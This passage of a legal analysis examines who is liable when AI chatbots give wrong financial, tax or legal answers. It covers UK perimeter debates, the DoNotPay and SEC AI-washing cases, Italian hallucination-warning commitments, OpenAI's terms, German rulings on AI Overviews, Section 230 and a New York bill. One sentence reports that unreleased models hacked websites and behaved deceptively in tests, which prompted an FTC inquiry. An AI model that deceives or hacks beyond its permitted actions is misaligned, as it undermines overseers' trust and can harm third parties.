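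In its latest statement found for this report, on 30 November, the FCA said that AI agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). A spending limit would help someone whose agent buys too much, but not the father, who approved the purchase himself because he trusted the recommendation.

### Should the perimeter move?

The best argument for extending the perimeter is that the father needs the same protection whichever kind of tool he uses. He cannot judge the fund himself, which is why Parliament regulates advisers. A chatbot may be more persuasive than an adviser because it is always available and adapts to what he tells it. Leaving it unregulated also disadvantages authorised firms, since they pay for compliance and complaints while their unregulated competitors do not.

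Trade bodies emphasise the last point. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, which represents wealth managers and financial advisers, calls for a level playing field. Tighter rules on free chatbots would benefit PIMFA's members, but the argument may still be right, because an authorised firm that could give good automated advice cheaply may decide against it if an unregulated chatbot can undercut it.

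The argument against is that without a chatbot, the father would probably ask a friend, watch a video or do nothing. An adviser who charged £200 an hour and needed eight hours to assess his finances and write a recommendation would cost him £1,600, a tenth of his savings. Mills estimates that British savers keep £300 billion in low-interest accounts. Someone with £16,000 would earn £480 more a year by moving it from an account paying 1 per cent to one paying 4 per cent. A chatbot that points this out is useful, even if it sometimes gets other questions wrong, as with the ISA limit.

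Requiring full authorisation could stop chatbots from helping people with their finances. A provider would have to assess suitability and keep records for every user who mentioned money, so it might block financial questions instead. Wealthier people would still have their advisers, so those left without help would mostly be the people the rules were meant to protect.

This drawback is real, but it does not justify leaving everything as it is. Greg Davies of the consultancy Oxford Risk told International Adviser that "a plausible-sounding chatbot" would not close the advice gap. The father's experience supports him, since a free chatbot's answer can still cost someone £5,306. Nobody seems to know how often that happens compared with the number of people who move their savings to a better account, and the perimeter review needs to collect this evidence most.

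Under the Designated Activities Regime, the Treasury can also bring a specific activity within FCA rules without requiring every company that carries it out to be authorised. Those rules could, for example, require chatbots to ask about debts and emergency savings before they name a fund. Mills would also consider letting authorised firms give more individual support through AI, and proposes a publicly backed AI service to improve people's financial skills. Both would give the father a better place to ask his question, but neither would compensate him if he still asked an unregulated chatbot.

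Stricter rules would be sensible where a chatbot's provider takes payment from the companies whose products the chatbot recommends. Mills warns that referral deals and paid placement could become established before regulators address them. If the technology fund's manager had paid for the fund to appear in the answer, the provider would be earning money as a salesperson does, and the case for treating it as one would be strong. Rules aimed at such payments would not affect ordinary explanations of savings accounts.

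They would not cover an unpaid mistake, which is what harmed the father. Parliament could address that by letting the ombudsman hear complaints about chatbots without requiring their providers to become authorised advisers. But the ombudsman normally charges a business several hundred pounds for each case beyond a small free allowance, even if the business wins. That fee is more than a customer paying £20 a month brings in over a year, and a provider facing thousands of complaints might still decide that questions about funds are not worth answering.

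## DoNotPay and other actions over misleading claims

Consumer protection law applies to chatbot companies whether or not they need a licence. An authority can act on what a company told its customers, or failed to tell them, without first deciding whether its software practises law or gives investment advice. The best-known example is the US Federal Trade Commission's case against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer".

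### A robot lawyer that no lawyer had tested

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, DoNotPay charged ordinary subscribers $36 every two months. It promised them "ironclad" letters demanding payment, contracts tailored to their needs and the power to sue anyone at the press of a button. Its website quoted the *Los Angeles Times* as calling its robot's work "astonishingly similar" to a human lawyer's, but the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site the newspaper runs for young writers.

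The service did much less than this. An assault victim who chose "Sue Now" could describe the incident only in a short phrase. The chatbot then invited questions but answered all of them with the same irrelevant message about updating personal details. It produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a sum of money and a warning that refusing to settle could be expensive. Another feature supposedly checked a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address.

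The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer, that its staff had not checked the quality of most of the documents and advice, and that it had not hired any lawyers to do so. The service relied partly on OpenAI's ChatGPT, but the FTC brought its case only against DoNotPay, which had made the claims.

### Why nobody had to prove a bad outcome

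The main charge was that DoNotPay's claims were false, misleading or "not substantiated" when it made them. Under American advertising law, a company that makes a factual claim without good grounds breaks the law even if the claim later turns out to be true. Some subscribers had complained that their documents were unusable, but the lack of testing would have been enough to support the charge without those complaints.

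Private claimants have a harder task. MillerKing, an Illinois law firm, sued DoNotPay for false advertising and for practising law without a licence. In November 2023 a federal judge dismissed the case because the firm had not alleged losing any clients or income.

DoNotPay settled with the FTC without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, dated 14 January 2025, bars it from claiming that its service operates like a human lawyer unless it has reliable evidence, produced by qualified people using methods their profession accepts. The same rule covers claims about other professional services, such as accounting. The order lasts 20 years, and a breach can lead to civil penalties. MLex's *US FTC finalizes order over bogus 'robot lawyer' AI claims* (2025) dates the public announcement to 11 February.

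### What subscribers received

DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, which the FTC may use for refunds. A subscription cost $36 every two months, or $216 a year, so the money would cover one year for about 890 people. The FTC had limited bargaining power because the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021) that the agency could not get refunds by going straight to court, as it usually had. It now generally has to issue its own order first, then prove in court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

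Suppose a builder owed a DoNotPay subscriber $4,000. She sent him a DoNotPay letter, waited for a reply and missed the deadline to sue. The FTC's settlement might return her $216. To recover the $4,000 from DoNotPay, she would have to bring her own claim, and the FTC Act gives her no private right of action. She could try suing under a state consumer law, but she would have to prove that the advertising misled her and caused the loss.

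DoNotPay also had to email everyone who first subscribed between 2021 and 2023, if it had their address. In its replies to public comments, the FTC (2025) described the email as a notice about the limitations of the legal features. The required text is less useful than that, because it explains that the FTC considered the advertising unsupported and that DoNotPay has changed it, but does not suggest that customers have their documents checked. A couple with a DoNotPay prenuptial agreement would not learn from the email that their agreement might not protect them.

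Two advocacy groups wanted a stricter order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center asked for mandatory warnings about inaccurate legal advice, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for audits before and after launch. The FTC refused both requests because it thought requiring evidence for future claims was enough. DoNotPay can therefore sell an untested letter generator as long as it does not mislead customers about what the generator can do.

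Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, was comfortable with that result. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he accepted that relying on DoNotPay's documents could have "ruinous consequences". But he did not endorse the State Bar of California's allegation that DoNotPay had practised law without a licence, and he doubted that the public would benefit from enforcing lawyers' monopoly against a company that honestly advertised a more limited service.

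The bar's experience shows why a binding order matters. The bar opened its investigation in November 2021, and two months later DoNotPay's chief executive promised to drop the "robot lawyer" slogan. According to the FTC, the company was still using it in 2023.

### False claims about AI in investment advice

The SEC has used a similar approach against investment advisers. On 18 March 2024 it announced settlements with two firms that had exaggerated their use of AI, a practice known as AI washing (SEC, 2024). Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

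Delphia, based in Toronto, told investors that it used its clients' data to train AI that could predict which companies were "about to make it big", but it had no such system. JD Supra's *New Settlements Demonstrate the SEC's Ongoing Efforts to Hold Companies Accountable* reports that Delphia admitted this after SEC examiners questioned its statements. Delphia corrected some of the statements but went on making others. It paid a penalty of $225,000.

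The case of Global Predictions, a San Francisco firm, is more relevant to chatbot users because its platform used a chatbot to recommend how they should divide their investments, according to Latham & Watkins' *SEC Announces First Ever Enforcement Actions for AI Washing*. The firm falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Davis Polk's *Investment management funds regulatory update March 2024* (2024) adds that it advertised more than $6 billion in assets on its platform while reporting to the SEC that it managed none. It also claimed that its models beat the International Monetary Fund's forecasts by 34 per cent, without explaining what the figure measured. Its penalty was $175,000, and the SEC also objected to a clause in its contract limiting its liability.

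The SEC did not have to show that any client had lost money, because the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Capital Gains* (1963) that an adviser can violate the Investment Advisers Act without intending to harm clients or harming them. This makes enforcement easier, but the penalties bear no relation to clients' losses and are not compensation. A Delphia client may have made a good return. An adviser that described its AI accurately but recommended an unsuitable fund would not have committed this violation, although it might have broken its duties to the client.

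### DeepSeek and the English warning

DoNotPay and the two investment firms exaggerated their claims about their products. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, objected that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had not disclosed enough about its chatbot. The chatbot was free, and DeepSeek told the authority that it ran no advertising campaigns in Italy.

The AGCM opened its proceeding on 2 April 2025 over concerns that DeepSeek did not adequately warn users about hallucinations, meaning false or invented output. A notice below the chat box read "Generated by AI, for reference only", and a similar one appeared in answers on medical, legal or financial matters. The AGCM (2025) noted that the notice was in English even when people wrote in Italian. DeepSeek replied that no AI company could eliminate hallucinations and that its warnings were sufficient.

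It nevertheless offered changes, and on 16 December 2025 the AGCM made them binding and closed the case without finding an infringement. DeepSeek had 90 days to do the following:

- show a permanent notice in Italian telling users always to check answers, both below the chat box and on the registration page
- add a separate warning inside answers on sensitive subjects such as law and finance
- translate its terms of use into Italian
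- work on reducing hallucinations by filtering its training data, training its models further and giving priority to authoritative sources

If DeepSeek breaks these commitments, the authority can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million, and repeated breaches can lead to a suspension of business for up to 30 days.

The last commitment is the only one that could prevent a wrong answer, and also the hardest to enforce. According to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026), DeepSeek must report on the measures it has taken but need not show that errors have fallen. It is easy to verify that the warnings appear, but a saver who reads "check its accuracy" below an answer about pension tax still has to find out how. A warning in her own language may also make it harder for her to show that she reasonably relied on the answer if she sues.

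The proceeding took less than nine months and affected every Italian user at once, which no individual lawsuit could have done. Settlements make such speed possible but leave the law less certain. Because the AGCM never ruled on whether the English notice was unlawful, another provider could still defend a similar one. GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* notes that the decision does not directly bind other companies, although it shows what kind of warning the authority considers effective.

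The AGCM has continued with similar cases. It announced in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026) that it had also accepted commitments from the French company Mistral and the Turkish company behind NOVA AI, which gives access to several chatbots. Mistral agreed to tell users in its terms not to treat output as a substitute for legal, tax or medical advice. On 16 November 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Antitrust* reported a new proceeding against Use AI, which sells access to models including GPT, Claude and Gemini. That case concerns subscription terms as well as hallucinations, and the authority has 270 days to finish it.

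### When European consumers can claim compensation

The Italian rules and the German law behind the Hamm judgment both implement the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The Directive covers misleading statements and omissions of important information that are likely to change an average consumer's decision. PPC Land reports that the AGCM counts choosing a free chatbot as such a decision, so the rules can apply even to providers that charge nothing.

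A company like DoNotPay would have much the same problem in Europe as in the United States. Under the Directive, a court or authority can require a company to prove a factual claim and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the company fails to do so.

Since 2022, the Directive has also required EU countries to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to compensation, which the FTC Act does not offer them. National law can set the conditions. Suppose a woman in Milan pays €15 a month for a chatbot advertised as giving "tax answers checked by accountants", but no accountant checks them. The chatbot gives her the wrong filing date, and she has to pay a €2,000 penalty. She could argue that the false promise led her to subscribe and trust the answer, and claim both the penalty and her subscription fees. She would have to prove that connection, whereas a public authority could stop the advertisement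 without proving it.

Her claim would be much weaker if the provider had promised nothing about accountants and had displayed a clear warning in Italian. The answer and the penalty would be the same, but she would have no misleading statement or omission to base her claim on. She could argue, as in the German clinic case, that the wrong answer was itself misleading information from a business, but a filing date is not information about the provider or its product.

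Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide for itself whether a company has broken consumer law. Before then, it had to ask a court to act. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it can fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover and require them to compensate consumers. Its first cases under these powers, opened in November 2025, concerned online pricing and sales tactics, not AI.

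British consumers' own rights are narrower. Under rules dating from 2014, a customer who made a contract or payment because of a misleading statement can claim foreseeable financial losses, unless the company took all reasonable precautions. The rules do not cover mere omissions, so a customer could use them against a provider that falsely advertised that accountants checked its advice, but not against one that only failed to warn her.

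### The FTC's 2026 inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is now investigating companies far larger than DoNotPay. It began the inquiry in summer 2026 and on 14 October sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena that lets it gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. A spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

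The FTC has not published its demands. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites a person familiar with them, who said that each was more than 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that on 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

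The inquiry followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. The October reports, which are the latest found, don't mention wrong legal or financial answers. The inquiry is most likely to reach such answers through the marketing documents. For example, a provider might truthfully advertise that its model had passed a bar exam. The FTC considers the overall impression an advertisement creates, so it could ask whether customers would take this to mean the chatbot can handle their own lawsuit. A prominent warning to consult a lawyer would help the provider, but a sentence buried in its terms of use probably would not.

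State authorities can also act. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

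## Terms of use and platform immunity as defences

A provider's terms of use bind most users who sue, but not regulators or state attorneys general. OpenAI gives Americans and Europeans different contracts, so two people who lose the same amount through the same wrong answer can have very different legal positions. Providers can also try to invoke laws that protect online platforms from liability for other people's content, but these laws fit chatbots poorly because a chatbot composes its own answers.

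### Two contracts for one chatbot

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individual users in the United States and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its *Europe Terms of Use* cover residents of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The table compares the US terms as of July 2026 with the European terms' rules for private users as of September 2026.

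| Subject | United States | Europe, private use |
|---|---|---|
| Company on the other side | OpenAI OpCo, LLC, in Delaware | OpenAI Ireland Ltd; for British users, OpenAI OpCo, LLC |
| Accuracy | Output may be wrong and does not replace professional advice | The same warning |
| Promise about the service | None; OpenAI provides it "as is" | Reasonable skill and care |
| Limit on liability | The last 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | No fixed sum |
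| Disputes | Arbitration, with an opt-out and an exception for small claims courts; no class actions | The user's local courts |
| Governing law | California | The law of the place where the user lives |

Europeans who use ChatGPT for business are subject to much the same liability cap as Americans, and to California law and San Francisco courts, as far as the law allows. A freelance designer in Lyon could therefore have full consumer rights when she asks about her own income tax, but far fewer when she asks about her customers' VAT.

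Both contracts also forbid using output about a person for decisions with a legal or material effect on that person, such as credit or housing decisions. The rule seems aimed at landlords and employers who use ChatGPT to judge other people. OpenAI could try to apply it to someone who acts on an answer about her own taxes, but a court would probably find that reading strained.

### What the American cap leaves of $15,000

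Suppose a woman in Ohio has overpaid her federal income tax by $15,000. She pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and asks it how long she has to claim a refund. It answers five years, but the usual limit is three years from filing the return. She applies four years after filing and gets no refund.

She has paid $240 over the last 12 months, which is more than $100, so the cap is $240. Even if she proved everything else, she could recover only 1.6 per cent of her $15,000 loss. A user of the free version could recover at most $100.

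She may not get the $240 either. The terms also exclude "consequential" damages, which probably include a lost refund because it results from how she used the service. OpenAI does not promise accuracy, so she would struggle to identify a promise it broke. She could sue in negligence instead and argue that the cap covers only liability "under these Terms", but OpenAI would reply that the separate exclusion of consequential damages is not limited to liability under the terms.

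California law generally lets a company limit its liability for ordinary negligence but usually not for gross negligence. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a company cannot cap damages for harm it causes wilfully. To avoid the cap on either ground, the woman would need evidence that OpenAI did something much worse than provide a wrong answer, such as deciding to ignore test results showing that ChatGPT regularly invented tax deadlines.

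Unless she opted out within 30 days of opening her account, she must also take her claim to a private arbitrator or a small claims court. She must first try to settle the dispute informally for 60 days, while the time limit for her claim is paused. OpenAI promises not to seek its legal fees from her in arbitration unless her claim is frivolous. Ohio's small claims courts hear cases worth up to $6,000, so she would have to give up most of her claim to use one.

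The ban on class actions may protect OpenAI more than the cap does. If 10,000 subscribers each lost money through the same error, their capped claims would add up to $2.4 million, enough to interest a law firm. Few of them would find it worthwhile to pursue $240 alone. The Supreme Court upheld a similar ban in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). OpenAI's terms do allow similar arbitrations to be grouped in batches of up to 50 once the same lawyers have filed at least 25.

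Google's May 2024 general terms for American users set a similar cap of $200 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater. A Gemini subscriber paying $20 a month could therefore recover up to the same limit of $240, and a free user up to $200. Google tells users not to rely on its services for legal or financial advice. Unlike OpenAI, it does not require arbitration, and disputes go to the courts of Santa Clara County, California.

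### A ban on advice that requires a licence

OpenAI's users must also follow its usage policies, which it changed on 29 October 2025. The new wording bars people from using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request, and that lawyers who had celebrated the change as the end of its legal advice were wrong. OpenAI said it had not changed the model's behaviour. In the 2026 audit by Escher and colleagues, GPT-5.5 still applied employment law to one worker's resignation.

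OpenAI had already told developers who built products on its models not to provide tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified person. The October text, which Nippon Life cites in its lawsuit, put a similar rule into a single policy for everyone, including ordinary ChatGPT users.

It is unclear whether the rule covers the woman in Ohio. It prohibits the "provision" of advice, which better describes passing ChatGPT's answers on to clients than asking about one's own refund. The rule's reach also depends on local licensing law. A tenant in England can ask ChatGPT to assess her lease without breaking the rule, because anyone there may give that advice, but a tenant in Illinois who asks the same question might be breaking the rule.

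Oliver Roberts, a lawyer at Holtzman Vogel, told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI could countersue a user who accused it of malpractice, because the user would have broken its terms. That would be a bold claim, and a judge might well ask why OpenAI forbids a use that its own product allowed without objection. The terms seem more useful to OpenAI as evidence that the user should not have relied on the answer.

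Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, argued in the same article that a malpractice claim needs some kind of agreement to give legal advice, and that the policy makes it harder to find one. In *Togstad*, an American court found an attorney-client relationship without a formal agreement, but the adviser was a lawyer.

### Why the European contract has no consumer cap

OpenAI would take a considerable risk by putting the liability cap from its American terms into its European consumer terms. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. The Directive lists terms that may be unfair, including some compulsory arbitration clauses and terms that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when a business performs badly. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012),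 the Court of Justice held that national judges may not rewrite an unfair term to make it acceptable, so a company that sets its cap too low can lose it altogether.

Under German law, a company cannot use standard terms to exclude or limit its liability to consumers for gross negligence. If it breaches an essential contractual duty through ordinary negligence, German courts generally let it limit its liability to typical, foreseeable loss, but no further. A missed deadline is a foreseeable result of a wrong answer about deadlines, so a €240 cap would probably fail if accuracy were part of an essential duty. The provider would argue that its essential duty is to run the chatbot, not to get every answer right.

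OpenAI's European liability clause, read literally, could make the company liable for users' foreseeable losses even if it has done nothing wrong. When OpenAI has acted with professional diligence, it accepts responsibility only for loss that its breach of the terms caused "or" that was reasonably foreseeable at the start of the contract. Courts usually treat such a clause as limiting existing liability rather than creating new liability, but the Directive requires them to choose the reading that favours the consumer when a term is unclear.

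The promise of reasonable skill and care gives users a stronger claim. If the Englishwoman who withdrew her pension had used ChatGPT, she could rely on this promise without having to establish a duty of care in negligence. She would still have to prove that OpenAI had been careless in building, testing or running the service, because the promise does not guarantee correct answers.

### When a wrong answer breaks the contract

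The EU's 2019 Digital Content Directive requires digital services to match both the contract and what consumers can reasonably expect of services of the same type, given the provider's advertising. If a wrong answer means the service fails to meet these requirements, a consumer may not need to prove negligence. The directive covers paid subscriptions and many free services for which consumers provide personal data.

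If a service falls below the ordinary standard, the provider avoids liability only if it specifically told the consumer about the shortcoming before the contract and the consumer expressly and separately accepted it. A general warning is not enough. A statement that "output may not always be accurate" hardly identifies a particular shortcoming, and ticking one box to accept all the terms is not separate acceptance.

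The provider's better argument is that there is no shortcoming to accept, because nobody can reasonably expect a general-purpose chatbot to be right every time. This seems correct for an isolated error on an obscure rule. It is much less convincing if the chatbot regularly gets a common deadline wrong while its competitors get it right, or if the provider has advertised it as a tax assistant. The comparison with competitors resembles the Hangzhou court's standard of average market reliability, but under the Directive the consumer does not have to prove fault.

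The burden of proof also helps the user. For a continuous service such as a subscription, the provider generally has to prove that the service met the required standard during the period of supply. A court would still have to decide what counts as proof for a chatbot. The provider might offer the chatbot's average accuracy on tax questions, while the user would want its accuracy on refund deadlines.

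The Directive entitles her to have the service put right, to a price reduction or, if the failing is more serious, to end the contract. None of these remedies repays €15,000, and EU countries decide for themselves whether to award damages. Germany does, and it presumes that a business that breaks a contract was at fault unless it proves otherwise. A German subscriber who persuaded a court that ChatGPT fell below the standard could therefore recover a purely financial loss, which the EU's product liability rules exclude. No European court seems to have ruled on such a claim over a chatbot's answer.

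In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires paid digital content to be of satisfactory quality and traders to provide services with reasonable care and skill. It is unsettled whether a chatbot subscription is digital content, a service or both. The classification matters because a consumer must prove carelessness to show a breach of the service standard, but not of the quality standard. A company cannot exclude either obligation in a consumer contract. The Act's fairness test also covers notices outside the contract, such as a line of text below the chat box.

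A warning can nevertheless protect a provider more easily in Britain than in the EU. Under the British Act, a problem does not make digital content unsatisfactory if the trader specifically drew it to the consumer's attention before the contract was made, and the consumer need not accept the problem separately. "This chatbot often gets tax deadlines wrong" would probably be specific enough, but few providers would want to give such a warning at sign-up. The Act's quality standard for digital content also does not normally cover entirely free chatbots.

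### People who never accepted the terms

A contract normally cannot take away the rights of someone who is not a party to it. If the woman in Ohio had asked about her mother's refund, her mother could sue OpenAI without facing the $240 cap or the arbitration clause. Nippon Life is in the same position over Dela Torre's use of ChatGPT.

Although the terms do not bind the mother, to bring a claim she would still need to show that OpenAI owed her a duty of care, and she might have less reason to rely on an answer she never saw. A warning can also count against someone who has not agreed to it. If her daughter forwarded the answer with the warning attached, OpenAI could argue that the mother should have checked the deadline.

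OpenAI's terms can affect who finally pays such a claim. Businesses and organisations, but not private users, must cover OpenAI's costs if their use of the service leads a third party to sue. If a small accountancy firm used ChatGPT under these terms and gave a client a wrong deadline, and the client sued, OpenAI could ask the firm to pay for defending the lawsuit.

Some third parties are themselves bound by a provider's terms of use. In *Battle v. Microsoft* (2024), a man sued over AI-generated search results in Bing that had confused him with a convicted criminal. Although his complaint concerned what other people might read, a federal judge in Maryland sent the case to arbitration under Microsoft's terms.

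### Google's summaries before the Munich court

The EU's Digital Services Act protects companies that carry or store information for other people. A hosting service, for example, is not liable for illegal material uploaded by a user unless it knows about it and fails to remove it promptly. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has given search engines similar protection for the pages they list. Google tried to rely on these rules when two Munich publishing companies objected to its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results.

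In January 2026 Google's autocomplete suggested a search for the name Verlagshaus24 and the German word for "scam", which produced a summary that began with "Yes". The summary linked the publishers to subscription traps run by unrelated companies and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. The publishers complained on 2 February, first by letter and email and then through Google's online form. A search eight days later still produced similar text.

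On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop making most of these claims (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). It found that the summaries were Google's own content because the AI had organised and evaluated the search results in its own words. Above all, the summaries contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The first source they cited did not mention the publishers.

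The court gave three reasons why the protection for search results did not extend to Google's summary. First, a search engine cannot investigate every page it lists, but Google can compare its own summary with the pages behind it. Second, people need links to navigate the internet but can manage without a summary. Third, if Google were protected, the publishers might have nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked pages had never made the false claims. The court therefore refused to apply the exemption for hosting services.

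Google also argued that users know AI can be wrong and can follow the links to check. The judges replied that a speaker remains responsible for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. They added that a summary would be much less useful if users had to check every link. TCI Law notes that AI Overviews on legal topics now include a line telling users to consult a professional, but it is unclear from the judgment whether any warning appeared at the time.

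The ruling is provisional. Google said on 12 June that it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). It had one month to do so. In August 2026, the case's entry in Bavaria's official database named no appeal court, and no appeal ruling had appeared by early December, so it is uncertain whether Google appealed.

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II rejected a perfume company's claim against Google in its *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026). Google's AI Overviews had named cheaper imitations of the company's scents and linked to the sellers. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the judges thought users would see these texts as a search aid rather than Google's own advertising, partly because a search result supported each statement. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers the Berlin approach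 and warns that treating every summary as the provider's own statement could encourage overly restrictive moderation.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Berlin court was deciding whether Google had used a trademark to promote its own business, and a company can write a text entirely by itself without doing that. The summaries in Berlin also largely followed their sources, while those in Munich did not. A chatbot that accurately repeats a tax office's web page and links to it is closer to the Berlin case, while one that invents a five-year deadline is closer to the Munich case. If the chatbot invented the deadline without searching the web, its provider cannot even point to another page as the source of the error.

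The user's part in producing the answer could still affect liability. In an earlier Munich copyright ruling (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), the court held a language model's operators responsible for what it produced in response to simple prompts, but accepted that responsibility can shift to a user who provokes the output. A provider could try this argument against a user who asks a leading question, though a plain question about a refund deadline does not provoke the answer.

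If other courts follow the Munich ruling, a provider sued by someone who has lost money will not be able to argue that it was only storing or finding somebody else's information. But the ruling does not itself give that person a claim. The publishers sought only an order to stop, which does not require fault and which the Digital Services Act allows even against companies it protects from liability.

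### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the main American protection for online platforms. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If a user posts false tax advice on a forum, people who follow it can generally sue the user but not the forum. Unlike the European exemption, this protection generally continues even after someone tells the forum that the post is false.

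Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court applied this definition to a flat-sharing website. The site lost its protection for compulsory questions about matters such as sex and sexual orientation because it had helped to create the allegedly discriminatory content. It kept its protection for what users wrote in an open comment box.

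A chatbot's provider could argue that its model only recombines text that other people wrote, in response to a prompt the user wrote. This argument has some force when the chatbot accurately quotes a tax blog that is wrong. It is weak when no source contains the false deadline, because only the provider's system produced it. The woman in Ohio wrote the prompt, but her claim is about the chatbot's answer.

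At the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content goes beyond selecting other people's material, so section 230 may not protect it. The Court decided the case without interpreting section 230. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous video to a ten-year-old girl was the company's own expression, which section 230 did not protect. Under that reasoning, text written by an AI system seems even less likely to be protected than a recommendation of someone else's video. But other appeals courts have held that section 230 does protect recommendations.

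No American appeals court seems to have decided whether section 230 covers a chatbot's own text. The early cases have focused on other issues. Character Technologies sought dismissal in *Garcia* mainly on free speech grounds, and OpenAI won the best-known defamation case about ChatGPT without relying on section 230.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun rights group. ChatGPT at first responded that it could not open the link he had given it. It then produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon found that the accusation was false and did not publish it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

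On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not read the document, and OpenAI had warned users in its terms and on screen that output could be wrong. Riehl also had material about the real lawsuit and did not believe the accusation. The judge gave the warnings considerable weight but considered them together with everything else Riehl knew.

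She also found no evidence of carelessness. OpenAI had described its work to reduce errors, and Walters had not shown what a careful company would have done differently. In her view, offering ChatGPT to the public was not negligent merely because it could make mistakes. Finally, she found that Walters had suffered no actual loss, since the only reader had not believed the story.

The woman in Ohio has a stronger case than Walters in some ways. She believed the answer, nothing in the conversation suggested that ChatGPT had not understood her question, and she lost $15,000. But she has to show that she trusted ChatGPT, which Walters did not have to do because he was suing over his reputation. OpenAI can use the same warnings to argue that her trust was unreasonable. She has also accepted the terms, which contain some of those warnings and the $240 cap.

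The finding on carelessness is the part of the ruling most likely to matter in advice cases. A claimant who showed that ChatGPT gave the wrong deadline would face the same objection as Walters unless she could also name a precaution that would probably have prevented the mistake.

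## New York's bill and the opposite reform

A user who cannot identify a precaution that the provider failed to take would do better under a law that let users sue over the wrong answer itself. New York's Senate Bill S7263, as introduced by Senator Kristen Gonzalez in April 2025, came close to doing this. In May 2026 the Senate narrowed the bill to chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals and removed users' right to sue. Most commentary describes the earlier version. Texas and Utah have instead relaxed their licensing rules for legal software.

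Suppose a debt collector sues a man in the Bronx for $3,000 on a credit card he last paid four years ago. New York allows three years for such lawsuits, so he has a complete defence. He asks a chatbot whether the collector is too late, and it answers that the limit is six years. So he doesn't tick the box for that defence on the court's answer form, and the collector wins.

### Two versions of one bill

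As introduced, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would have barred a chatbot's "proprietor" from letting it give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it. A proprietor was anyone who owned, operated or deployed a chatbot, including a government body, but not a developer that only licensed its technology to a proprietor. A harmed person could sue for actual damages, plus legal fees if the violation was wilful. The proprietor could not escape liability by telling users they were talking to a machine.

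The man in the Bronx would have had a good claim under that text, because he had described his own case and New York courts define practising law as giving legal advice to particular clients. He would not have had to show that the provider owed him a duty of care, although the word "permit" left it unclear whether he would have had to prove some kind of fault.

The version that the New York State Senate printed on 26 May 2026 instead forbids an "operator" to "knowingly permit" a chatbot to impersonate a real or fictitious professional in a way that would be unlawful for a person. The definition of operator no longer mentions government bodies, and it still excludes developers that license their technology to an operator. Only the attorney general can enforce the ban. She can ask a court for an order to stop, penalties of up to $15,000 a day and any other remedy the court considers appropriate,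 which might include repaying users. The bill's title still refers to "liability for damages", but the text doesn't entitle users to damages.

Disclosure is still no defence, which makes sense for a chatbot that displays an AI label and then gives a user a false bar number. But an operator is not liable if the user produced the impersonation by deliberately getting round its terms of service or safeguards.

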